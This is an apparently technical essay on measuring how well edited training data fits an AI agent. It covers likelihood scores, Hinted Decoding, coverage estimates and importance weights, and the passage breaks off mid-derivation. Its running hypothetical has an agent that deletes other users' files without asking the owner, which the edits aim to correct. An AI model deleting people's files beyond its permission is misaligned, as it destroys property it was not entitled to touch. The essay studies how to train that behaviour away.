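The main text of *Towards On-Policy SFT* leaves out the last two terms, but its appendix includes them. There, Zhang and colleagues assume that the difference in entropy is "bounded or negligible compared to the divergence" and conclude that the expected score is negative. A bound alone doesn't guarantee this, because the expected score is negative only if the divergence is larger than $H(p)-H(q)$, and text with little variety can break that condition.

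Suppose the agent gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and the writer of the foreign text always picks the likelier one. The divergence is 0.105 nats, the agent's entropy is 0.325 and the writer's is zero, so every such token scores +0.22. With the 50 equally likely sentence openings, an editor who always used the same one would diverge from the agent's behaviour by 3.91 nats but score exactly zero each time, because all 50 openings have the same score.

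An example in Meister and colleagues shows why a high score is also a warning. A biased coin lands heads 60% of the time. The single most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, yet nobody would believe it came from the coin. That sequence's centred log-likelihood totals +16.2, about eight standard deviations above zero. Edited records can also score unusually high if one template supplied every correction or if the teacher model wrote at a low temperature. An average well above that of the held-out rollouts therefore deserves the same attention as one well below it, although the error bound covers only low totals. Looking for repeated wording across records is a separate check, and the only one of these that would reveal the editor with the favourite opening.

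The score may also miss edits written by a skilled human. Meister and colleagues hypothesise that text seems natural to people when each word is about as surprising as one would expect from the context. If so, a careful human editor's text could score near zero even if it is nothing like the agent's.

Zhang and colleagues drop the same entropy terms when they derive the signal-to-noise ratio. Their ranking of the scores still holds, because the ratios for the raw and centred log-likelihoods have the same numerator. But that numerator differs from the squared divergence and is zero for some foreign text.

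### A few tokens make the difference

Real foreign text mostly scores lower. Zhang and colleagues compared reference answers from several data sets with the models' own answers, for models from the Qwen, DeepSeek, Mistral and Llama families. Total scores over whole answers separated the two well, but most tokens scored similarly in both, and a small number of very low-scoring tokens produced the gap. They attribute this to grammar fixing most words whoever is writing, so that style shows in only a few places, such as conjunctions and transitions.

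One of their comparisons shows how few tokens account for the average score. In a simple form of *self-distillation*, they gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a problem, its correct solution and a sample of the model's own writing, and asked it to write out the reasoning in its own style. The resulting tokens scored −0.113 on average, and 2.3% of them scored −5 or lower. Those tokens alone lower the average by at least 0.113, so they account for all of it.

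The self-distilled answers used the model's usual headings and phrasing, so they looked to a human reader like the model's own writing, but they still scored as unlikely. A reviewer could misjudge an agent's own repairs, such as those in FATE, in the same way unless the developer scores them under the deployment prompt.

A developer cannot tell from a low score whether to train on a token. Zhang and colleagues trained two models on mathematics while ignoring all tokens that scored below a cut-off. With cut-offs of −1, −5 and −10, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 52.7%, 55.0% and 52.8% on six benchmarks, and a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 55.7%, 59.1% and 52.5%. They conclude that the strictest cut-off removes tokens the model needs to learn from and that the loosest admits noise. The pattern depends heavily on one benchmark, a set of algebra word problems called AQuA, which accounts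 for four fifths of the smaller model's advantage at −5 over −1. A developer would be rash to reuse the −5 cut-off for safety data.

### Hinted Decoding

If text written with a hint scores as foreign, one can try to use the hint only where it is needed. Zhang and colleagues do this with a method they call Hinted Decoding. It runs the same model twice in parallel. One copy has the problem and the correct solution in its context, along with an analysis of the solution that it wrote beforehand. The other has only the problem. At every token the method mixes their log-probabilities:

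$$\log p_{\text{mix}}=(1-\lambda)\log p_{\text{hint}}+\lambda\log p_{\text{plain}}+\text{const}$$

The weight $\lambda$ grows with the entropy of the hinted copy's next-token prediction, at a rate set by a parameter $\beta$, up to a maximum of 1. When that entropy is low, as at a decisive step in a calculation, the hinted copy determines the output. When it is high, the choice is more often one of phrasing, and the plain copy determines the output instead. A constant $\lambda$ did worse than plain self-distillation.

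After the marker that introduces the final answer, only the plain copy writes. Otherwise the hint could lead to a correct answer despite faulty reasoning, and checking the answer would not reveal the fault. When the plain copy writes the answer, faulty reasoning tends to produce a wrong one, which a filter can remove.

The table shows what the method achieved on problems the model had failed in eight attempts.

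| $\beta$ | Correct answers | Average centred log-likelihood | Tokens above −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-distillation) | 100.0% | −0.113 | 97.74% |
| 1 | 91.7% | −0.064 | 99.36% |
| 3 | 95.8% | −0.058 | 99.35% |
| 5 | 70.8% | −0.016 | 99.57% |
| 10 | 54.2% | +0.048 | 99.85% |

The text is correct less often as it becomes more like the model's own. This is expected, because the model's own answers to these problems were wrong. The percentages are all consistent with a sample of only 24 problems, so the difference between $\beta=1$ and $\beta=3$ is probably noise, but the overall trade-off between similarity and correctness is large.

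Training on the rewritten answers helped a little more than training on self-distilled ones. In both cases, Zhang and colleagues kept the model's first attempt if it was correct and rewrote only the failures. On three competition benchmarks, a base model averaged 25.5% after Hinted Decoding and 25.0% after self-distillation, and a model specialised in long reasoning averaged 44.6% and 43.7%. The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct conflict. The main table gives 36.6% after Hinted Decoding and 33.5% before training, but the benchmark scores in the appendix average 34.1% and 33.6%. The preprint of *Towards On-Policy SFT* also claims better results than offline reinforcement learning, which learns from stored samples, while the abstract of the ICML version claims results "on par with" it.

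For a safety correction, the hinted copy could receive the repair prompt and the plain copy the deployment prompt. Zhang and colleagues tested only on mathematics and left agents to future work. The trade-off in the table suggests that, in the folder example, a high $\beta$ could yield a turn 12 that sounds exactly like the agent because it deletes the files. Every rewritten action therefore needs a new safety check.

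### Why a useful correction has to look unlikely

Training data that the model finds likely has advantages. In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025), for example, higher-perplexity data was associated with larger losses on other tasks. But if a developer ranked safety corrections by likelihood and kept only the most likely, they would be corrections the agent already makes, and training on them would change little.

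Diao and colleagues studied why fine-tuning damages a model's general abilities. They found that external training data contain many tokens with both low probability and low entropy, which they call "confident conflicts", while a model's own rollouts contain few. In a pilot experiment, they ignored tokens in the bottom 15% on both measures, and most of the damage disappeared. The token that begins the question to the file owner has a probability of 0.02 and an entropy of 0.098, so it fits their description of a confident conflict.

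Both groups have designed training losses that reduce the weight of such tokens, and in the folder example both losses would almost remove the correction. Diao and colleagues multiply each token's loss by its entropy, scaled so that the maximum is about 1. The edit token would keep 3% of its normal weight. Zhang and colleagues multiply the loss by $p_t^{\,\exp(-\varphi_t)}$. For the edit token the exponent is about 45, and $0.02^{45}$ is around $10^{-76}$. They intend this as a delay, with the token regaining its weight once the policy has moved closer to it. But the token itself would contribute almost no gradient, so any movement would have to come from the rest of the training data. Their fixed cut-off of −5 would be less drastic and keep this edit. When a single alternative dominates, the cut-off removes tokens with a probability below about 0.0065, which are the corrections an agent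 needs most.

Diao and colleagues acknowledge that their method is unsuitable where the aim is to override a prior belief, and that it will protect a model's errors if the model is confident in them. Their results also show drawbacks in ordinary use. When they ignored the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy, a model's average score in mathematics fell from 68.3% before training to 65.6%. In a test on tool calls, ordinary fine-tuning raised a benchmark score from 60.5% to 61.4%, while their weighted loss raised it to 60.8%, a third of that gain. The average on general benchmarks fell from 81.1% to 74.8% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 77.5% with the weighted loss, which avoided a little under half of the drop.

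A developer who wants the correction therefore has to accept some confident conflict, but can try to confine it to the tokens that carry the safety decision. Conflict over the teacher's stylistic habits, such as a favourite conjunction, is unnecessary.

### Learnable correction or foreign style

The average score over a corrected action cannot distinguish an action the agent rarely takes from one it often takes but would word differently. For example, suppose two agents' records each contain a 40-token question to the file owner. The first agent almost never asks, so the question's first token scores −3.81, and the rest is in the agent's normal wording and scores about zero. The second agent already asks half the time, so the decision to ask scores about zero, but the editor has inserted "Kindly" where this agent would almost always write "Please", and that word scores −3.81. Both actions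 average −0.095. Training on the first record makes the agent more likely to ask, while training on the second mainly makes it more likely to write "Kindly".

Reading the separate scores together, always relative to the held-out rollouts, gives a better idea of what a record would teach.

| Edit point | Rest of the corrected action | Continuation | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Same as held-out rollouts | Same as held-out rollouts | A decision the agent rarely makes but can express and follow up: the most promising case |
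| Low | Several very low tokens on connecting words or formatting | Very low tokens keep appearing | Foreign style, or a mismatch in template or tool syntax |
| Near zero, with high probability | Same as held-out rollouts | Same as held-out rollouts | The agent already does this, so the record teaches little |
| Low | Same as held-out rollouts | Very low wherever the text depends on what happened at the edit | A continuation that does not follow from the correction, such as text left over from the original run |
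| Any value | Higher than held-out rollouts | Higher than held-out rollouts | Template phrases or text sampled at a low temperature |

The edit token's rank adds information that its probability and centred score don't contain. If asking the owner has a probability of 0.02 and a single alternative has 0.98, asking is the agent's second choice. A token with a probability of 0.0001 could be its third choice or its three-hundredth, and it seems easier to promote a second choice than to introduce something the agent would never consider. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in its *rank-surprisal ratio*, which divides the sum of a text's token ranks, each capped at 100, by the sum of the tokens' surprisals (negative log-probabilities). A low ratio indicates text whose tokens have high surprisal but still rank near the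 top of the model's list.

Yang and colleagues illustrate the ratio with a simulated model that has a dominant habit and a weaker one. Text that followed the weaker habit had an average token probability of 0.10, an average rank of 4.3 and a ratio of 1.30. Text from an unrelated source had almost the same average probability, 0.08, but an average rank of 11.6 and a ratio of 2.23. They found that the ratio predicted results after training better than average surprisal did, though only for reasoning problems and not for agents or safety corrections.

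When the pattern is unclear, it can help to reword the corrected action without changing the action itself, ideally with wording from the agent's own samples. If 100 samples from the history after turn 11 include two in which the agent asks the owner, those two questions are already in its own style. Low scores caused by style should disappear after the rewording, and any low score that remains at the edit point comes from the decision to ask.

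## Measuring whether the data covers the situations the agent reaches

A likelihood score measures how probable a correction is once the agent is in the recorded situation, but not how often the agent reaches that situation or whether it reaches others that are missing from the records. To measure that, the developer needs *coverage*, the share of the agent's rollout histories that have a sufficiently similar history in the training data.

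The count has to start from the rollouts, because starting from the data would instead measure how much of the data is relevant to the agent. If all the edited records come from one very common situation, every record resembles something the agent does, but many rollouts may still have no match. A data set could also match every rollout and contain thousands of situations the agent never meets. The extra records waste training time but don't lower coverage.

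A rollout has a separate history at every turn, so the developer must also decide which turns to count. The history at turn 1 contains only the instructions, so it will have a match whenever the data include a similar task. For safety edits, the relevant turn is the one where the agent decides whether to take the unsafe action. In the folder example, suppose the agent performs 200 clean-up runs, and each reaches a point where it could delete another user's files. The developer sorts these runs and 400 edited records by where the agent could have read who owned the files.

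| Where the owner's name appears | Agent's rollouts | Edited records |
|---|---|---|
| In the latest directory listing | 140 | 400 |
| Only in a listing many turns earlier | 40 | 0 |
| Nowhere, because the agent reached the files through a link | 20 | 0 |

Of the 200 rollouts, 140 pass through a situation that the data contain, so coverage is 70%.

These rollouts must come from new runs, not the ones the editors worked on, and preferably from tasks that are not in the data. An edit that replaces a single action keeps the agent's own history, so each rollout the editors worked on would match its own edited record exactly, and coverage would be 100% regardless of the data.

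### The concentrability coefficient

Offline reinforcement learning has a precise measure of how well a set of recorded runs covers a policy. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, define the *concentrability coefficient* of a policy $\pi$ as the smallest number $C^\pi$ for which

$$\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}\le C^{\pi}\qquad\text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a$$

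Here $d^\pi(s,a)$ is how often the policy reaches the state and takes the action, and $\mu(s,a)$ is how often the pair occurs in the data. The coefficient is the largest ratio of the first to the second. It is never below 1, and, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, a value close to 1 means that the data look like the policy's own runs. Much of the earlier theory took the maximum over all possible policies, which is a much stronger requirement than covering a single policy because the data must include everything any policy might do.

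Since $d(h,a)=d(h)\,\pi(a\mid h)$, the ratio reflects mismatch in both histories and actions. To measure coverage, one can leave out the actions and compare only how often each history occurs. In the folder example, the ratio is 0.70 for the situation in the first row and infinite for the two situations without records. In theory, if the best policy has an infinite coefficient, no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the policy that produced the data, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

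Suppose the editors now add one record for each missing situation. The coefficient falls from infinity to $0.20/(1/402)$, or about 80, while coverage rises to 100% because every rollout has a match. The coefficient is the more sensible measure here, since one record in 402 will do little to correct a failure that occurs in a fifth of the agent's runs. In Rashidinejad and colleagues' bounds, the amount of data needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the coefficient, except when the coefficient is very close to 1. A developer who reports coverage should therefore require several matches per rollout and state how many.

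The theory usually applies the coefficient to the best policy, but coverage here is defined for the agent's current policy. For a safety correction, the two policies reach the same histories up to the decision and different ones afterwards. Measuring coverage of the current rollouts therefore shows only whether the data includes the histories in which the correction has to begin.

The coefficient is impossible to compute for text histories. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, points out that it depends on the best policy, which nobody knows. Replacing the best policy with the current agent removes that obstacle, but exact histories almost never repeat. The first 11 turns of the folder run contain about 660 agent tokens. At 0.25 nats per token, their joint probability is around $10^{-72}$. Nearly every rollout history will occur once in the rollouts and never in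 the data, so the ratio of counts will be infinite for almost all of them.

Calculating probabilities instead of counting requires knowing the density of the process that produced the data. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *The Coverage Principle* that this density is generally unknown unless the data come from a teacher model whose log-probabilities are available. Human editors cannot supply log-probabilities.

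Chen and colleagues also define a less extreme quantity, the *coverage profile*, which is the probability that the ratio reaches a threshold $N$. They apply it to single responses, to test whether a pre-trained model gives enough probability to the responses in its data. Their model therefore takes the place that the data have here. In their graph-reasoning experiments, for large $N$, the profile was a better predictor than the Kullback–Leibler divergence of whether one of $N$ attempts would succeed, because an average divergence can hide a badly covered minority. The profile also works for histories. With a threshold of 10, the folder data still leave 30% of the agent's histories badly covered after the editors add the two single records.

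### Sorting histories into classes by hand

The table of folder situations is the simplest practical estimate. The developer lists the features of a situation that determine which action is safe, labels every rollout history and every data history by those features, and counts the rollout histories whose labels match enough data histories. Steier suggests a similar visual method, which divides states into a grid and looks for cells that the policy visits but the data doesn't cover.

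Hand-made classes can capture a detail as small as one name in a directory listing, but only if someone thought to include it in the list of features. If the agent deletes files more readily after a tool returns an error, and the list doesn't mention errors, the classes will look covered even if the data contain no such errors. A longer list helps only up to a point, because ten yes-or-no features make 1,024 classes, and 200 rollouts will leave most of them empty. A language model can do the labelling, but it may miss a small detail in a long context, so a person should check a sample of its labels.

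### Distance to the nearest history

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, ideally so that texts with similar content have vectors close together. The developer embeds each rollout history at the decision turn and each history in the data. A rollout counts as covered if the distance to its nearest data history is below a threshold.

The developer can use the held-out batch of rollouts to set the threshold, for example by measuring the distance from each held-out history to its nearest neighbour in the reference sample and taking the 95th percentile. A second batch of the agent's own rollouts would then achieve about 95% coverage. Comparing the data's coverage with this figure is fair only if the data and the reference sample contain the same number of histories, because the nearest neighbour gets closer as histories are added. Each run should contribute only one history, since consecutive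 histories from the same run share most of their text.

This method is weakest at detecting a safety-relevant detail in a long context. Suppose a history has 6,000 tokens and the file owner's name appears once, in a line of 12 tokens. If the embedding were a plain average of token vectors of length 1, rewriting the whole line could move it by at most 0.004. Real embedding models weight tokens less evenly, but a run that deletes the user's own files has much the same subject as one that deletes a colleague's. The method may therefore treat a record in which deleting was right as covering a rollout in which deleting was wrong.

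The developer can check whether the estimate detects a change of ownership by changing only the owner's name in a copy of a history and measuring how far the embedding moves. If it moves by less than the threshold, the estimate misses the change. Embedding a short summary of the facts that matter to the decision would help, though someone then has to decide which facts those are, as with hand-made classes. Style can cause the opposite error, since a wordy teacher's description of a situation may lie far from the agent's terse description of the same situation.

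### A classifier for data and rollouts

A classifier can learn for itself what separates the two sources. The developer takes equal numbers of histories from the data and from the rollouts, trains the classifier on one part of them to tell which source each came from, and scores the other part. If $c(h)$ is the classifier's probability that history $h$ came from a rollout, then

$$\frac{c(h)}{1-c(h)}\approx\frac{d(h)}{\mu(h)}$$

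which is the history part of the ratio in the concentrability coefficient. A score of 0.5 gives a ratio of 1, and a score of 0.95 gives 19. Steier recommends this method and turns the ratios into importance weights. Steier also advises *cross-fitting*, in which each part of the sample takes a turn at being scored by a classifier trained on the rest, because a classifier scored on its own training examples gives biased estimates. For agents, all histories from one run have to stay in the same part, or the classifier can recognise a run it has already seen.

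A classifier uses any difference between the two sources, relevant or not. A difference in tool-call syntax lets it separate them perfectly and makes every ratio enormous, even if the situations are identical. Training the same classifier on two batches of the agent's rollouts gives a baseline for chance differences, but only converting both sources to one format removes formatting differences.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of coverage. It rises when the data contain situations the agent never reaches, which are harmless, and barely changes when the data lack a situation the agent rarely reaches. Suppose 2% of rollouts reach a situation missing from the data, and the histories are otherwise indistinguishable. The best possible classifier would label 51% of the histories correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The developer should instead look at the scores of individual rollout histories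 and read the ones with the highest ratios.

Steier pairs the classifier with *ridge leverage scores*, which measure how well the data represent a direction in a space of features such as embeddings. If the rows of $X$ are the feature vectors of the data, a vector $x$ has the score

$$\tau(x)=x^{\top}(X^{\top}X+\lambda I)^{-1}x$$

where $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. Steier computes the scores for the data points, but the formula also works for a rollout history. With $\lambda=1$ and vectors of length 1, a direction that 99 data histories share scores 0.01, and one that never occurs scores 1. The method can be fooled by combinations. If some records involve other people's files and others involve a recursive delete command, a rollout with both may get a low score although the data never show the two together.

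### How Lauffer and colleagues measured the growing distance

One can also fit a probability distribution to each set of embeddings and compare the distributions. Lauffer and colleagues, whose takeover method lets an expert model finish runs that the agent has started, used this approach to show how the agent's behaviour diverges from the expert's. They chose 10 software tasks at random and generated 50 rollouts per model at a temperature of 0.1. The agents had 7 and 32 billion parameters, and both had already trained on trajectories from the expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

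At each turn, they embedded the entire history up to that point as a vector of 4,096 numbers. They then drew groups of 10 embeddings, resampling where necessary, and fitted a Gaussian (a bell-shaped distribution with a mean and a covariance) to each group. The *Fréchet distance* between two Gaussians with means $m_1,m_2$ and covariances $S_1,S_2$ is given by

$$F^2=\lVert m_1-m_2\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(S_1+S_2-2(S_1S_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

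They averaged the distance over every pairing of an agent group with an expert group. As a baseline, they measured the distance between random subsets of the expert's trajectories.

The distance between agent and expert dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising more steadily. The expert-only baseline stayed very low. In Lauffer's post *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*, the 7- and 32-billion-parameter agents diverged from the expert by similar amounts. Training on an expert's trajectories evidently did not keep the agents' histories close to the expert's, which is what we would expect if errors compound.

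The size of the distance is less reliable. A covariance matrix in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million separate entries, but ten embeddings contain only 40,960 numbers. A covariance fitted to ten points has variance in at most 9 directions and none in the other 4,087. The Fréchet distance can still be computed, but it is biased upwards. If embeddings varied equally in all directions, two samples of ten from the same distribution would have a squared distance of about twice that distribution's total variance, although the true distance is zero. Real embeddings vary mostly in a few directions, which reduces the bias but does not remove it.

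Lauffer and colleagues also plot a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which showed similar trends. For Gaussians, computing it requires inverting a covariance matrix, and a matrix with 4,087 empty directions has no inverse. They must have simplified or adjusted the matrices to get finite values, but they don't explain how.

The expert-only baseline partly addresses this objection, because it comes from the same procedure but stays low. However, it reflects only how much the expert's runs vary. If the agent's runs vary more, and increasingly so at later turns, the bias also grows and looks like growing distance. A baseline computed from two halves of the agent's own rollouts would separate this bias from real distance. Later turns also include only the runs that haven't ended. Many of the 32-billion-parameter agent's failures in a separate evaluation were loops, so the comparison at turn 40 may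 partly be between a stuck agent and an expert on a long task.

The Fréchet distance does not measure coverage, even when it is estimated perfectly. It is symmetric, so it does not show whether situations are missing from the data or superfluous. It also depends only on means and covariances. A situation that occurs in 2% of the agent's rollouts shifts the mean by 2% of its distance from the rest, however dangerous it is.

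### Did covering the agent's histories improve training?

The takeover method puts the agent's own histories into the training data, so its results are evidence about whether coverage matters. Lauffer and colleagues kept only non-repetitive trajectories that passed all the software tests, and evaluated the trained models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. The table shows their results for the 32-billion-parameter agent.

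| Further training data | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 expert trajectories | 36.0% |
| 961 takeover and 961 expert trajectories | 39.0% |
| 961 takeover and 2,000 expert trajectories | 40.0% |
| Takeover data, with the agent's own turns also in the loss | 31.8% |
| Takeover data, without the filter for repetition | 36.4% |

The even mixture solved 23 more problems than 2,000 expert trajectories alone, a difference of 4.6 percentage points. If the two scores are treated as independent, the difference is about one and a half standard errors, which favours the takeover data but is not conclusive. The smaller agent also improved, from 13.3% to 17% on a different version of the benchmark, and takeover data helped it more than expert trajectories did.

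Comparing switch times is a more specific test, because the later the expert takes over, the further the data reach into situations the agent created. Lauffer and colleagues made three sets of 372 takeover trajectories, with switches at turns 0–6, 7–15 and 16–30, and added 372 expert trajectories to each. The trained agents solved 31%, 32.4% and 32.6% of 500 problems. They conclude that later switching helps more, but the whole range is 8 problems, about half a standard error, and the agent had solved 31.2% before this training. The sets also differ in run length. Lauffer and colleagues discarded any run that the agent finished before the switch, so the late-switch set contains only runs long enough to reach it.

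Data that came entirely from the agent did worst. Training on the agent's own successful rollouts severely reduced its performance at 32 billion parameters, even after filtering for test results and repetition, and made little or no difference at 7 billion. Such data have almost no history or action mismatch, so they would be the closest on every measure of distance. Including the agent's own turns in the loss on takeover data likewise removed nearly all of the larger agent's improvement. Closeness to the agent is therefore not enough when the agent's own actions need correcting.

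Lauffer and colleagues measured how far the agents' rollouts were from the expert's, but not how far each training set was from the rollouts. They also never correlated distance with the result of training, so the study does not establish that its distance predicts that result. The growing distance and the benefit of takeover data are two separate findings that fit the same explanation.

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) tests a version of DAgger in which histories come from both agent and teacher. The two take turns at random within a run, and the teacher's share shrinks over time. After this training, agents with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters scored 27.3% and 29.8% on SWE-bench Verified. The method did better than training on the teacher's trajectories, and it beat *on-policy distillation*, in which every history comes from the agent alone,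 by 3.9 and 3.6 points.

On-policy distillation did not perform better, although coverage alone would predict that it should. Li, Qiang and colleagues suggest that a weak agent working alone often fails early, and the teacher then gives advice on runs that are unlikely to succeed. The two methods also use different losses, so the histories may not explain the whole difference in results. Still, the result is a reason to weight histories by their importance to the task instead of counting every rollout history equally.

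### What a single drift number leaves out

In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, Nie (2026) tested whether a single measure of how much a model's rollouts changed could explain the side effects of training. Nie trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model in several ways on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and measured *retention*, the share of its original scores on the TruthfulQA and MMLU benchmarks that the model kept.

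To measure drift, Nie sampled rollouts from the original and the trained model on the same prompts, cut them into prefixes (the prompt plus the text so far), and described each prefix by simple features of its words. The comparison uses the *maximum mean discrepancy*. With a function $k$ that scores the similarity of two texts, and with $x,x'$ from one model and $y,y'$ from the other, it is based on

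$$\mathbb{E}\,k(x,x')+\mathbb{E}\,k(y,y')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y)$$

This measure is zero if texts from different models are, on average, as similar as texts from the same model. It doesn't require fitting Gaussians or estimating a covariance matrix, so it avoids the biggest problem with the Fréchet distance.

| Training | Drift | Retention | GSM8K score (0.448 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild fine-tuning | 0.00956 | 1.0008 | 0.512 |
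| Aggressive fine-tuning | 0.01093 | 0.8258 | 0.420 |
| Distillation from the aggressively tuned model, on the student's own prefixes | 0.01092 | 0.9515 | 0.466 |
| Distillation from the mildly tuned model, on the student's own prefixes | 0.01470 | 0.9810 | 0.512 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.01098 | 0.9902 | 0.472 |

Three of the models drifted by almost the same amount, yet one kept 83% of its other abilities and another kept 99%. The model that drifted furthest kept 98%. Nie concludes that a single drift number is not enough, and that it also matters which situations the training covered and whether the learner can recover from them.

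The first half of that conclusion is well supported for this number. But the study has no noise floor, so the three nearly equal figures may only show that word features are too crude to tell these models apart. The evidence for the second half is weaker, because it comes from one small model and the training methods differ in more than their source of histories. Nie acknowledges the small scale and crude features, and presents the results as support for a hypothesis. The drift also differs from coverage, because it compares a model before and after training and does not involve the training data, so nobody could use it to choose between data sets before training.

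### Coverage of the failures

Overall coverage counts safe and unsafe rollouts equally, although the edits are meant to correct the unsafe ones. Suppose the agent deleted another user's files in 50 of the 200 folder runs. In 10 of these the owner's name was in the latest listing, in 28 it was only in an early listing, and in 12 the agent had arrived through a link. Only the first 10 have a match in the data, so coverage of failures is $10/50=20\%$. Coverage of the safe rollouts is $130/150$, or 87%, which raises overall coverage to 70%.

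If training prevented every unsafe deletion in the covered situation and changed nothing elsewhere, 40 unsafe runs would remain, and the failure rate would fall only from 25% to 20%. Any further improvement would require the agent to generalise to situations unlike those in the data. Models often generalise, so low coverage of failures is a warning sign, but it doesn't set a limit on improvement.

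In this example, the agent fails in 7% of covered situations and 67% of uncovered ones. The uncovered situations are probably hard for both the agent and the editors. An agent deciding whether to delete a file can easily overlook a name that appeared many turns ago, and so can an editor searching old runs for something to correct. Missing records do not explain the higher failure rate, because the agent has not yet trained on any of the records.

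Estimates for failures are based on small samples. If 10 of 50 failures have a match, the 95% confidence interval for the match rate runs from about 11% to 33%, which is narrow enough to distinguish 20% from 70%. An agent that fails once in a hundred runs needs about 5,000 runs to produce 50 failures. The developer can collect failures faster by choosing tasks that provoke them, but the estimate then applies to those tasks, not to ordinary use.

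The developer can also use the 40 unmatched failures to choose which records to make next. Steier gives a worked illustration, rather than a reported experiment, in which a policy moves through a grid of 100 squares. A data set of 5,000 runs with random movement fails the coverage checks for this policy, but adding 200 runs near the badly covered squares is enough to pass them. Targeting matters for the folder data too, where another 400 records of names in the latest listing would leave coverage of failures at 20%. After the editors correct some of the 40 runs, the developer has to measure coverage again on new rollouts, because the corrected runs now match themselves.

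## Measuring how unequal the importance weights are

A trajectory's *importance weight* is its probability under the agent's policy divided by its probability under the process that produced the data. A trajectory with a weight of 3 is three times as common among the agent's rollouts as in the data. The weight reflects both the actions in a trajectory, which likelihood scores assess, and the situations, which coverage assesses.

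Statisticians use these weights to estimate how one process behaves from records of another. Suppose the records come from a cautious agent that asks the file owner in half of its runs, while the agent we want to study asks in 2%. Runs with the question get a weight of $0.02/0.5=0.04$ and runs without it get $0.98/0.5=1.96$. Out of 100 records, the 50 with the question count as 2 and the other 50 as 98, which matches the studied agent's rate. If the two processes differ a lot, a few records get very large weights and the rest hardly count, so the inequality of the weights can be used to measure how far apart the processes are.

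### Deriving the weight

Let $x$ be the task, $o_t$ the tool result that follows action $a_t$, and $\mu$ the policy of the process that produced the data. The environment returns $o_t$ with probability $P(o_t\mid h_t,a_t)$. If both processes face the same tasks and the same tools, the weight is

$$w=\frac{p(x)\prod_t \pi(a_t\mid h_t)\,P(o_t\mid h_t,a_t)}{p(x)\prod_t \mu(a_t\mid h_t)\,P(o_t\mid h_t,a_t)}=\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_t\mid h_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid h_t)}$$

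The environment's probabilities cancel, so nobody needs to know how likely a given directory listing was. Only one ratio per turn remains.

The cancellation fails if an editor or a simulator invented the tool results. The denominator then contains the inventor's probability $Q(o_t\mid h_t,a_t)$, and each invented result leaves a factor of $P/Q$ in the weight. Suppose a simulated file owner answers immediately in 90% of cases and real owners do so in 30%. Records with an immediate answer need an extra factor of $1/3$, and records without one need a factor of 7. In practice, neither probability is known. If the real environment could never return the invented result, the weight is zero, as it is for a spliced record in which the agent asks for permission and then reads that the files are gone.

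Choosing which runs to edit also changes the denominator of the importance weights. Li and colleagues list filtering by reward as one reason training data stop being a sample from the policy, and editors usually filter for runs that went wrong. In the folder example, a quarter of all runs failed, but 70% failed when the owner's name appeared only in an early listing. If the editors work on every failure, runs with the name only in an early listing are $0.70/0.25=2.8$ times as common in their material as in the agent's rollouts. Even the turns they copy unchanged from these runs then need a factor of $1/2.8\approx0.36$ in their weights.

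### The missing denominator

The main obstacle is that a hand-edited trajectory has no known sampling probability. When a person writes "May I delete these files?", there is no record of how likely they were to write that sentence. There are three ways to supply this probability, which is the denominator of the importance weight, or to avoid needing it, and each rests on different assumptions.

If a language model wrote the edit, the developer can compute the denominator from that model's log-probabilities. This works only if the scoring uses the same prompt, temperature and model weights that produced the edit. For example, an agent's own repair might have a probability of 0.6 under the repair prompt and 0.02 under the deployment prompt, which gives a ratio of 0.02/0.6 ≈ 0.033. The method also assumes that nothing filtered the output afterwards. If a checker accepted three quarters of the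 candidates, including this repair, the repair's probability among accepted candidates is 0.6/0.75 = 0.8, and the ratio falls to 0.025.

For human edits, the developer can fine-tune a model on the edits and use its probabilities instead. This requires enough edits for the model to learn the editors' habits. Small errors also add up over a correction: an error of 0.05 nats per token, always in the same direction, changes the ratio for a 40-token correction by a factor of about 7. An imperfect model on average assigns too little probability to edits it has not seen, which makes the weights too large. It tends to make the opposite error on its own training examples.

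The classifier used to estimate coverage gives the ratio directly, so there is no denominator to compute. This method assumes a shared format and classifier probabilities that are accurate even near 0 and 1. Whole trajectories are usually so easy to tell apart that the ratios go to zero or infinity. Restraining the classifier from such extremes makes the weights look more equal than they are. The method therefore suits single decisions better than whole trajectories.

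### Effective sample size

The usual summary of inequality is the *effective sample size*, which Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, define for $n$ weights as

$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size equals the number of records, $n$, when all weights are the same and approaches 1 when a single weight dominates. If nine records have a weight of 1 and a tenth has a weight of 11, the effective sample size is $20^2/130$, or about 3.1. A weighted average over the ten records is then about as precise as a plain average over three, provided the weights are not strongly related to the quantity being averaged.

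Because a trajectory's weight is a product, inequality grows quickly with length. Assume that the logarithm of each turn's ratio has a normal distribution with variance $s^2$ and that turns are independent. The logarithm of the weight is then normal with variance $Ts^2$ after $T$ turns. Importance weights average 1 over the data if the data can contain everything the agent does, which fixes the mean of the logarithm at $-Ts^2/2$. The average squared weight is

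$$\mathbb{E}[w^2]=\exp\left(-Ts^2+2Ts^2\right)=\exp(Ts^2)$$

For large samples the effective fraction is $\mathbb{E}[w]^2/\mathbb{E}[w^2]$, so

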